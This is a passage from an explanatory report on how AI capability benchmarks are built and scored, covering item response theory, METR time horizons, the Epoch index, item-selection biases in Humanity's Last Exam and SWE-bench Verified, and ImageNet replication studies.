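Faulty items make estimates of high ability even less reliable. If the answer key is wrong for three of the hundred easy items, the system of ability 5 scores about 96%, which Rasch's formula converts to an ability of 3.3. Near the ceiling, a few mislabelled items or careless slips can change the estimate more than a real difference in ability would.

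### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, fits a similar curve to results on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. It doesn't infer the difficulty of a task from how AI systems do on it. It uses the time that skilled people need. Contractors attempt the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks there were no usable timings, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, so METR used an expert's value. Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits

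P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the system's time horizon and β is a slope. This is the logistic curve again, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is 50%. Setting P to 80% gives a second, shorter horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a slope of 0.6, a 50% horizon of 12 hours goes with an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours.

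A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works, and it doesn't imply an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is a fair guide to average success on tasks of a given length, but it misses much of what makes a particular task hard for a model.

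Test information explains why the longest horizons are so uncertain. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The interval widened again with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the width to a nearly saturated benchmark. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours, so the upper half of that interval was outside the range METR had tested. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

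METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks restore information at the top of the scale, but Cotra notes that in the earlier suite, human times were most often guesses for the long tasks.

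Because so few tasks are informative, the choice of curve also matters. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) refitted Opus 4.6's results after changing every failure on a task under 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results had improved. A logistic curve gives a strong system almost no chance of failing a very easy task, so a few such failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, and some doubled the 80% horizons. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of its high scores on a few machine-learning research tasks.

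The distortion can also make an estimate too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* attributes this to the two-to-four-hour tasks, which lowered the curve because the model solved none of them.

The trend is more robust than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The intervals around the horizons widened by 14%, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the horizons' doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, because it scales all the horizons equally. The doubling time would change if the factor grew with task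 length, which could happen if METR's stronger contractors took the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI publishes an index that covers many benchmarks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They apply the logistic curve to whole benchmarks, giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

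score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

Their table covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contained 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 it would have held if every model had been tested on every benchmark. The method fills the gaps by using models that have scores on more than one benchmark.

Suppose that every slope is 1 and that model X scores 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 0, which places X at 0. Model Y scores 88% on the same benchmark, so Y is at 2. Y also scores 27% on a second benchmark, so that benchmark has a difficulty of 3. Model Z has taken only the second benchmark and scores 50%, so Z is at 3. X and Z have no benchmark in common, but comparing them through Y puts them three units apart. If the second benchmark's slope is also unknown, at least two shared models are needed to place it. Ho and colleagues excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks to make the overlaps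 larger.

Plain averages do badly on such incomplete tables. In one of Kang's simulations, eight cybersecurity products of known quality faced different attacks, and some of the weaker products faced mostly easy ones. Ranking the products by average success put the third-best first, while the item response model recovered the true order. When Kang simulated language models that had all taken the same tasks, both methods ranked them perfectly. Kang generated all the results from the item response model itself, so the simulations show how much the method helps if its assumptions are true, but don't test whether they are.

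Such data determine only relative positions on the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a commonsense benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale GPT-4 was at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year.

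The published index uses larger numbers for the same kind of scale. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts both models at the top of the index. Epoch AI had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, five points is about four months of progress.

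Positions at the hard end of the index are less certain because few models score well on the newest benchmarks. Most of the data therefore lie on the flat, lower part of the curve, where test information is low. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of those benchmarks as a result.

### How much is one unit?

The newsletter Understanding AI notes that GPT-2 could complete tasks that take people about two seconds and GPT-5 tasks that take around three hours, and suggests that GPT-5 could therefore handle tasks "5,400 times 'harder'". This figure is the ratio of the two human working times. On METR's logarithmic scale, the same change is about 12 doublings, which sounds much less dramatic. Whether either number measures difficulty depends on what counts as a unit of difficulty.

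One objection to hidden scales is that the spacing between positions is a convention, as well as the zero point. Suppose a company's best model is at 0 on some scale, at 1 a year later and at 3 the year after that. Yearly progress has doubled from one unit to two. If an analyst replaces every position x with log₂(1 + x), the three models are at 0, 1 and 2, and progress is steady. If the analyst also transforms the item difficulties in the same way and adjusts the success curve to match, every predicted score stays the same, so no set of test results could show which scale is right.

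Claims about acceleration depend on this choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. The same summary reports that Anthropic's rate of progress on the Epoch index has also roughly doubled. These ratios would change if some parts of the scale were stretched relative to others, but not if only the zero point or unit size changed, so the difference in numbers between the published index and the 2025 paper doesn't affect them.

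Defenders of the logistic scale can answer that its unit has a fixed meaning, since under Rasch's model a one-unit gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item. That is a good reason to prefer the scale to percentages, whose meaning changes from one benchmark to the next. It is a weaker reason to think that a unit at the top of the scale represents as much research effort or practical usefulness as a unit at the bottom.

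Another reply is that separately built scales have similar spacing. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from their capability estimates to the logarithm of METR's time horizons, using about 60% of the models that had both. The line explained 85% of the variation. It would have fit worse if one scale were badly distorted relative to the other. This is only partial support, because both methods use logistic curves, and a distortion shared by both scales would not show up.

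METR addresses the problem of units by tying the scale to hours of human work, which people already understand. Nguyen and Fithian examined how well human time predicts difficulty for AI, using the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR had assumed that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian allowed any rising curve, and let individual tasks be harder or easier than their length suggests. Their curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A system that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs little improvement to do thirty-minute ones, but much more to go from thirty minutes to five hours, although both steps multiply the human time by ten.

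The objection about bent scales only partly applies to this finding. If two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, no smooth relabelling of difficulty will put them far apart. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their result means that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty, so the growth in horizons from two to thirty minutes required little improvement in capability.

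### Which systems and items set the scale

In these models, an item's difficulty is estimated from the results of the systems that took it, so using different systems could in principle produce a different scale. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) partly addresses this concern for MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It reports a correlation of 0.99 between the difficulties estimated from two separate random groups of 500 openly available models.

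That is strong evidence that 500 models are enough to estimate the difficulties reliably for models of that sort. But both groups came from one leaderboard, and the thousand models on it covered only 50 combinations of base family and size, so two random halves were bound to be alike. The result doesn't show that the same questions would be hard for a new kind of model.

The choice of items is harder to defend in this way. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in their index, even though the questions would be the same. They also say that their 38 benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. This lean would affect only the precision of the results if all benchmarks measured one ability, but if they measure several, the mix of benchmarks determines which blend of abilities the index measures. In its March note,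 METR likewise names task selection as the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons, ahead of any choice of curve.

### When the data break the model

The statistical tools for item response theory come from human testing, where thousands of people may take a test of a few dozen questions. AI evaluators usually have few models and thousands of questions. The models also come in families, so their abilities tend to cluster rather than spread out smoothly as human abilities would.

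Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared four estimation tools that recent benchmark studies had used. They took item characteristics and spreads of ability from six widely used language-model benchmarks and simulated results with known abilities and difficulties under 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

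These results matter for work that uses item response models to criticise benchmarks. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a neural-network version of item response theory to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks and found "significant and varied shortcomings in their measurement quality". Jiang and colleagues tested four estimators, including one of the same type. A finding that a particular item is poor may be sound, but it must be based on enough AI models of varied ability. Jiang and colleagues' test was lenient because they simulated their data from item response models, and the estimators had problems even though the data fit the theory.

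Jo and Wilson doubt that the theory is true of AI systems. The usual statistical models of test-taking treat any variation that ability and difficulty don't explain as random noise. A person who slips on one question is about equally likely to slip on another. But language models make systematic errors, because their answers shift with the wording of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding text. A benchmark normally contains only one wording of each question. If a language model fails because of that wording, it will fail again on repeated attempts, and the statistical model will wrongly attribute the failure to low ability or a difficult item.

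Some of these faults can be fixed within the theory. Nguyen and Fithian's model allows tasks from the same family to be hard together and repeated attempts at one task to resemble each other. It predicted held-out results better than a straight-line version without these allowances. Jo and Wilson describe more radical alternatives, such as models that replace the single scale with a list of separate skills, each of which a system has or lacks. They propose that evaluators fill in a standard card stating which assumptions they made and why, and they don't claim that any one theory is best.

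If the assumptions of item response theory hold, a benchmark's makers can include as many hard items as they like without biasing the ability estimate. To convert that estimate into a success rate in the target domain, they still need to know the domain's mix of easy and hard tasks.

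## How benchmark items are chosen

The mix of easy and hard tasks in a benchmark results from decisions that its makers take before they score any model. They name a domain, pick a source of tasks, keep those that a program can grade, filter them by difficulty, have people check what remains, and cut the set to an affordable size. Each decision changes which tasks can get in, so each can move the score away from the target success rate. The direction depends on what drops out:

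| Decision | The score can come out too high if | The score can come out too low if |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the domain | the name covers harder kinds of task that the benchmark omits | the name covers easier kinds of task that the benchmark omits |
| Picking a source | models have seen the source, or its authors kept the problems simple | the source collects unusually hard problems, as olympiads do |
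| Keeping what a program can grade | open-ended tasks drop out and models do worse on those | a strict rule rejects correct answers |
| Filtering by difficulty | makers drop tasks that nothing has solved | makers drop tasks that current models solve |
| Human checking | reviewers remove vague requests, which real users also make | reviewers miss wrong answer keys |
| Cutting to size | the shorter set keeps a larger share of the easy tasks | the shorter set keeps a larger share of the hard tasks |

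Wrong answer keys and overly strict rules are technically scoring faults, but they enter a benchmark the same way. Only the last decision can be made without adding bias, by cutting items at random. This still adds some item-sampling error, because fewer items remain.

### Where the items come from

The review of 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues published in November 2025 is a broad survey of these decisions. They started from 46,114 papers in the proceedings of leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, narrowed them down with keywords and a language model, and had 29 expert reviewers read what was left. On how makers selected their items, the reviewers found:

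| Sampling method | Share of benchmarks using it | Share using nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted (define the space of tasks, then choose items in it strategically) | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion (apply a rule to a larger set, such as "recent articles only") | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random (define the space of tasks, then leave the choice to chance) | 17.1% | 7.0% |
| Convenience (take readily accessible data) | 27.0% or 39.3% | 12.3% |

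The last row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. In its results section, 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on convenience sampling and "another 27.0%" used it in part, for a total of 39.3%. In its recommendations, the total is 27.0%. For the other three methods, the larger figure includes the benchmarks that used the method alone, so the word "another" may be a mistake.

However, the table's other figures fit a total of 39.3% for convenience sampling better than 27.0%. The shares in the right-hand column add up to 47.6%, so the remaining 52.4% of benchmarks should have combined at least two methods. At most 49% could have done so if the total for convenience sampling is 27.0%, compared with 55% if it is 39.3%. The lower total could still be right if the reviewers recorded no method for about 16 benchmarks. Either way, convenience sampling was much more common than random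 sampling.

These shares are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect.

Of the 445 benchmarks, 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks and 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing sources. The recommendations give 38.2% as the share for benchmarks and exams together, which can't be right if 42.6% reused benchmarks alone. Language models generated at least some of the items in 31.2% of the benchmarks. Most benchmarks mixed several sources, but 7.7% took all their tasks from one earlier benchmark.

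Reused benchmark items reflect the choices of whoever first wrote them. AIME questions, for example, use manageable numbers because calculators aren't allowed, so a benchmark built from them overstates the mathematical ability of a model that struggles with awkward numbers. Drawing questions at random from old AIME papers wouldn't help, because those papers don't contain awkward numbers.

The need to grade answers narrows the choice further. Of the benchmarks, 81.3% used exact matching against a stored answer, 40.7% used only that method, and 13.0% used human ratings. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query that somebody needs, and 28.5% consisted entirely of tasks constructed for the test. Automatic grading can also lower scores. About a fifth of the benchmarks asked for answers in a structured format such as JSON, and a model may lose marks for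 giving the right answer in the wrong format.

The makers' claims were mostly modest, and reviewers judged only 18 papers' claims inconsistent with their definitions of the phenomenon. The definitions were often weaker than the claims. About a fifth of the papers gave no definition, and nearly half of the definitions given were of contested concepts. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks included statistical comparisons, so most makers didn't estimate even the errors that adding items would reduce.

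### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

For most capabilities, there is no list of the target domain's tasks to compare a benchmark with. Paid work is a rough exception. The US government's O\*NET database divides the country's jobs into occupations and lists the tasks in each, and two groups have used it to see which kinds of work benchmark items cover.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which contain 72,342 tasks. The researchers sampled the larger benchmarks and had a language model assign each sampled task to the kinds of work it resembled. Two people checked 90 of the assignments, with about 90% agreement. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management had 1.4% of the tasks and law had 0.3%. A lack of computer-based work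 can't explain the gap, because the researchers classed 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital.

According to Wang and colleagues, benchmark makers favour fields in which tasks are easy to state and a program can verify the results, because these are convenient. This one preference determines the domain, source and grading of items together. It probably also raises scores, because tasks that a program can check are the easiest ones for developers to train a model on by trial and error.

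The number of items in a benchmark is a poor guide to how many kinds of work it covers. SWE-bench has 2,294 programming tasks and touches 13% of the work domains in this classification, while WebShop has 12,251 online-shopping tasks and touches 9%. OpenAI designed GDPval to cover 44 occupations, and its 220 public tasks touch 48% of the domains, more than almost any other benchmark in the study.

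In October 2026 the company Mercor produced a similar map with a stricter count, *A benchmark map of the US economy*. It includes 29 benchmarks and counts an O\*NET task as covered if at least five benchmark items correspond to it. By that standard, about 5% of tasks (924 of 18,797) are covered, and 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task. These include 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics and 12 of the 89 for healthcare practitioners. Six of the 22 job families have no covered tasks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

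Coverage is also uneven within a field. Benchmarks are more likely to cover a task if its occupation has a large total wage bill and earlier research rated the task as exposed to AI. The benchmarks include many of lawyers' exposed tasks but hardly any of the equally exposed tasks of legal secretaries and court clerks.

Mercor reports a gap in AI evaluations and sells evaluations to fill it. Its *Frontier data for frontier AI* advertises benchmarks, evaluation environments and datasets, and names the top five AI labs as customers. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, announced a $750 million funding round that valued the company at $20 billion. The same piece pointed to "more than 800 distinct occupations" with workflows on which nobody has yet evaluated models, and offered to build evaluations for them.

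The map's figures depend on choices similar to those benchmark makers face. Mercor left out saturated benchmarks, those consisting only of questions, and most with fewer than 25 public tasks. The exceptions were its own APEX benchmarks, whose hidden items it can read. It also capped the number of benchmarks per job family because software engineering would otherwise have dominated. It acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is, by an amount that is hard to bound, and calls the results provisional. The 90% is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the gap. The skew towards computing is better supported, since Wang and colleagues found it with a longer list and no cap.

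A map of the tasks a benchmark covers records only whether items exist for each task. A score that people read as performance "at work" is too high if models do worse on the uncovered tasks, and too low if they do better.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The clearest case of filtering by difficulty is an exam whose makers admitted a question only after leading models had failed it. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the exam's paper, explains that a harder exam was needed because the best models had saturated MMLU by 2024, with scores above 90%. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and the data company Scale AI invited specialists to write questions at the limits of their fields and offered $500,000 in prizes. Each question needed a single short answer or a set of options so that a program could mark it.

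Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) submitted questions, which the system tested on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1, and rejected if the models solved them. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions had passed this test and went to expert reviewers. The public set has 2,500. Scale AI describes a further check for searchable questions. Models with web search helped identify suspect questions, and people audited each one and removed those with easily found answers. A backup pool supplied some replacements.

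On the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. Phan and colleagues call such low scores "partially by design". To see how much this selection can lower scores, suppose a model's chances of solving the candidate questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that it would average 50%. The makers let it try each question once and keep those it fails. A question it has a 90% chance of solving therefore has a 10% chance of being kept. The model's expected score on a second attempt at the kept questions is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of 1 − p, or (1/6)/(1/2), which is 33%. If the makers keep only questions that it fails five times in a row, its expected score drops to 14%, even though its ability hasn't changed.

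Filtering lowers some models' scores more than others. A second model that also averages 50% on the candidate items, but whose strengths are unrelated to the first model's, would still score 50% on the items that survive. Real models share many weaknesses, so a new model's advantage is smaller than that, but some of its lead over the models used as filters would appear even if it were no better than they are. This follows from the selection-bias formula, because the more likely the filtering model is to answer an item correctly, the less likely that item is to be included.

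The filter also lets in questions with wrong answer keys. If a contributor's answer is wrong, a model that gives the right one appears to fail, and the question passes. For example, if 5 in 100 submitted questions have a wrong answer key and the models solve 80% of the other 95, all 5 faulty questions get through (unless a model happens to make the same mistake), but only 19 of the sound ones do. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% of submissions to 21% of what reaches the reviewers.

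The reviewers could not easily catch every wrong answer, because the questions were designed to be at the edge of what specialists know. In July 2025 the research nonprofit FutureHouse pointed out in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* that reviewers didn't have to verify a full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse checked text-only questions in the two subjects with a literature-search agent and human experts, and estimated that published evidence directly contradicted 29% of the official answers. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest in 2002 as a share of terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, but physicists have made only a handful of atoms of this artificial element, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second, and it may not be a gas.

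The exam's makers ran their own checks and got lower figures. Experts disagreed with about 15% of the answers in the public set and about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. Disagreement doesn't prove an answer wrong, particularly on questions this obscure. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, certified only about a quarter as written, repaired nearly half, and left 689 marked as uncertain. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the corrections, so the faulty items had made this exam noticeably understate their ability.

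Scores have nonetheless risen quickly. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported a score of 74.2% with tools, compared with 8.0% for o1 in the original paper. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since o1 had no tools and the questions were selected partly because o1 got them wrong. Faulty items matter more at these higher scores. If 15–18% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 82–85%, so perhaps most of the questions Fable 5.2 still misses have wrong answer keys.

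That is a good argument for a cleaner exam, and the makers have released a refined version, HLE-Diamond. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it has 1,000 questions, 500 on reasoning and 500 on knowledge. The company uses it in its index of model intelligence and lists the original exam among its legacy evaluations. In the company's tests of October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond. The even split between reasoning and knowledge is another choice about what the average should measure. A model that is better at one than the other would get a different score if the split were 700–300, even with equally good questions.

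### SWE-bench Verified

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to code) in 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept a change if the project had merged it, it resolved a reported issue, and it came with tests, at least one of which failed before the change and passed afterwards. That left 2,294 tasks. A model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the change, and has to write a change that passes the tests. SWE-bench Verified is a later subset of these tasks, filtered mainly for fairness.

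Most of the tasks are bug fixes, with some requests for new features. Nearly all of the 12 projects are tools for programmers and scientists: the web framework Django, the algebra system SymPy, the machine-learning library scikit-learn, and packages for plotting, astronomy, testing and documentation. Django alone supplied 850 tasks, or 37%. The selection excluded changes without tests, however important, as well as work in languages other than Python or in companies' private code.

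OpenAI suspected that many SWE-bench tasks were unfair. For *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024), it hired 93 developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task for whether the issue was clear enough to act on and whether the tests would accept every valid solution. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, by which 38.3% of the tasks had underspecified issues and 61.1% had tests that might reject correct code. The screening removed 68.3% of the sample for these and a few other problems.

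About 540 tasks passed the fairness screening. OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500. The screening still unintentionally changed the mix of tasks. The share that would take more than an hour fell from over a fifth in the original benchmark to 9%, because long tasks had failed the screening more often. Django's share rose from 37% to 46%.

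GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new set. To check whether the new set simply had a larger share of easy tasks, OpenAI compared scores within each band of estimated difficulty. Scores rose within the bands too, which suggests that much of the gain came from removing tasks that no model could fairly be expected to pass. But the screening also removed vague issues, which programmers often receive and handle by asking questions or making a sensible guess. The new score is a better measure of skill at well-specified repairs, but it may overstate how often a model would resolve the issues users report.

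SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of coding agents for about eighteen months. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting it and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description in 59.4% of these tasks. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the tasks, was a test that required some detail of the original solution, such as a function name that wasn't in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue didn't describe.

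The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model kept failing, and flawed tasks are more common among those, just as wrong answer keys were more common in Humanity's Last Exam. The audit found flaws in 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time. Three ratings per task in 2024 had not been enough to find these flaws, which became obvious once models were good enough that the flaws were the only reason they failed.

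OpenAI's other reason was contamination, because every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks. The two problems make each other worse, since a model that remembers the original fix can supply the unmentioned function name and pass a test that a better programmer would fail. OpenAI recommended that developers instead report results on SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder set. Its complaint about tests that reject good code is separate from the question of whether project maintainers would accept the code that passes.

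### The case for choosing hard items

Benchmark makers have a good reason not to draw tasks at random. If most tasks in a domain are trivial for current systems, most of a random sample will be too, and the makers will spend money on items that every system solves.

Suppose that 95% of the tasks in a domain are easy and that two systems each solve 99% of those. One system solves 30% of the remaining hard tasks and the other solves 60%, so their overall success rates are 95.6% and 97.1%. To detect the difference between the systems four times out of five, at the usual significance level, an evaluator would need about 1,600 random tasks, even if both systems took the same ones. If all the tasks were hard, about 40 would be enough. When a good item costs hundreds of dollars to write, most benchmark makers can't afford the random sample.

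Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses easy items on purpose. Its 544 prompts are simple to explain, straightforward for people, and surprising for a leading model to fail, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Under ordinary scoring, with one attempt per prompt, the top five of 18 models all got between 96% and 98%. The prompts come in families of four, and requiring consistent success across a family spread the same five models from 80.5% to 92.4%. Easy items can therefore be informative, but these separated the top models only under the stricter scoring rule. The items are not a random sample, because Kelly and colleagues looked for prompts where a failure would be shocking.

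The defence works best for ranking. In the example with 40 hard tasks, the evaluator quickly and correctly learns which system is better. But users would see success rates of 95.6% and 97.1%, so a reader who takes the benchmark scores of 30% and 60% for success rates will badly underestimate both systems. The ranking can also be wrong if the system that does better on hard items does worse on ordinary tasks. Makers who select items deliberately could guard against both mistakes by stating what they filtered out and how much of the domain it represented, though they usually know only what they filtered out.

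For the same reason, no survey or history can show how much filtering changes scores. Measuring its effect on Humanity's Last Exam would require testing models on the rejected questions, which the exam doesn't include. SWE-bench's discarded tasks are public, so scores can be compared before and after screening, and GPT-4o's rose from 16% to 33.2%. But the screening removed unfair tests, vague issues and many of the longest tasks all at once, so we can't tell how much each removal contributed to the 17-point increase.

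## What happens when new items are drawn

Researchers can test how much a score depends on a benchmark's particular items by making new ones and running the same systems again. Some follow the original procedure as closely as they can, and others alter the existing items. Scores often drop, and the reason is hard to determine.

### New photographs for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same test pictures for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether the scores carried over to other pictures in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built new versions of the test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which has tiny images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks.

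Recht and colleagues collected new images from the original sources. For ImageNet, they took only Flickr photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to pick out the photographs that showed a given class, as ImageNet's makers had done. The share of workers who pick a photograph is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how recognisable it is. The researchers then chose 10,000 new photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones. The new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000 images.

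Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best model on the original ImageNet test set fell from 83% to 72%. But the order of the models hardly changed. The former leader dropped to third place, though it tied with the new leader to one decimal place, and most others moved by no more than two places.

The newest models lost the least on the new images. Each extra point on the old test went with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. If tuning to the old images had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning.

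Recht and colleagues sketch an explanation that resembles item response theory but uses the bell curve instead of the logistic one. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount, every model moves down the hidden scale by the same distance, and models near the top lose fewer points of accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results fit this closely. The best model lost 2.9 points and the weakest lost 12.5, but both losses equal 0.45 units on the scale of the bell curve. The other five models in the summary table lost between 0.42 and 0.47 units. Tuning that inflated some scores more than others would be unlikely to produce such similar losses, although Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect tuning that inflated every score equally.

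They also built two more ImageNet sets from the same pool of photographs. The average model scored 3.2 points below its original result on photographs that at least 70% of workers had picked, and 2.1 points above it on the ten most-picked photographs in each class. They had checked the labels in all three sets, so choosing different correctly labelled photographs was enough to move the average score by 14 points across the sets. That is roughly the whole range of scores among the convolutional networks (the standard image classifiers of the time) that came after AlexNet, the 2012 competition winner.

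### A bias in the replacements

The matched photographs should have been about as easy as the originals, but accuracy fell by an average of 11.7 points. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to the matching.

They explain the problem with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. If you flip every coin ten times, a few of the fair ones will come up heads every time. Those results match the rigged coins' results, but another ten flips would almost certainly reveal the difference. Recht and colleagues' selection frequencies, the share of workers who said a photograph matched its label, were similarly noisy because only about ten workers judged each photograph. Flickr's raw search results contain many mediocre photographs, and some of these scored well by chance.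 ImageNet's photographs had already been filtered once, so a new photograph with seven votes out of ten was probably less recognisable than an old one with the same score.

In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues show that when a new set is matched on n votes per photograph, a share n/(n + k) of it resembles the original benchmark and the remaining k/(n + k) resembles the unfiltered pool. The value of k depends on how the photographs' true selection frequencies are spread. With k = 4, the share resembling the unfiltered pool is 29% with ten votes per photograph and 9% with forty.

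To check this, they showed each old and new photograph to forty workers. Workers picked the old ones 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, although the new ones had scored slightly higher in the original measurements. When they repeated the matching with five of the original votes instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, which is consistent with their explanation. After correcting for the noise, they estimate that only 3.6 (±1.5) of the 11.7 points remain unexplained, so most of the drop was selection bias in the replication.

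Shankar et al. (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, found that humans scored the same on the old and new photographs, while every model scored lower on the new ones. A new test can therefore be harder for models even if people find it just as easy, which complicates any replication that relies on human solvers to check its difficulty.

### Contamination, harder items or chance

For language models, another possible cause is contamination. They train on text from much of the internet, which may include benchmark items or close copies of them. Contamination raises benchmark accuracy more than generalized accuracy.

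Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the items and would solve the rest at a rate g. Its score is then

m + (1 − m)g

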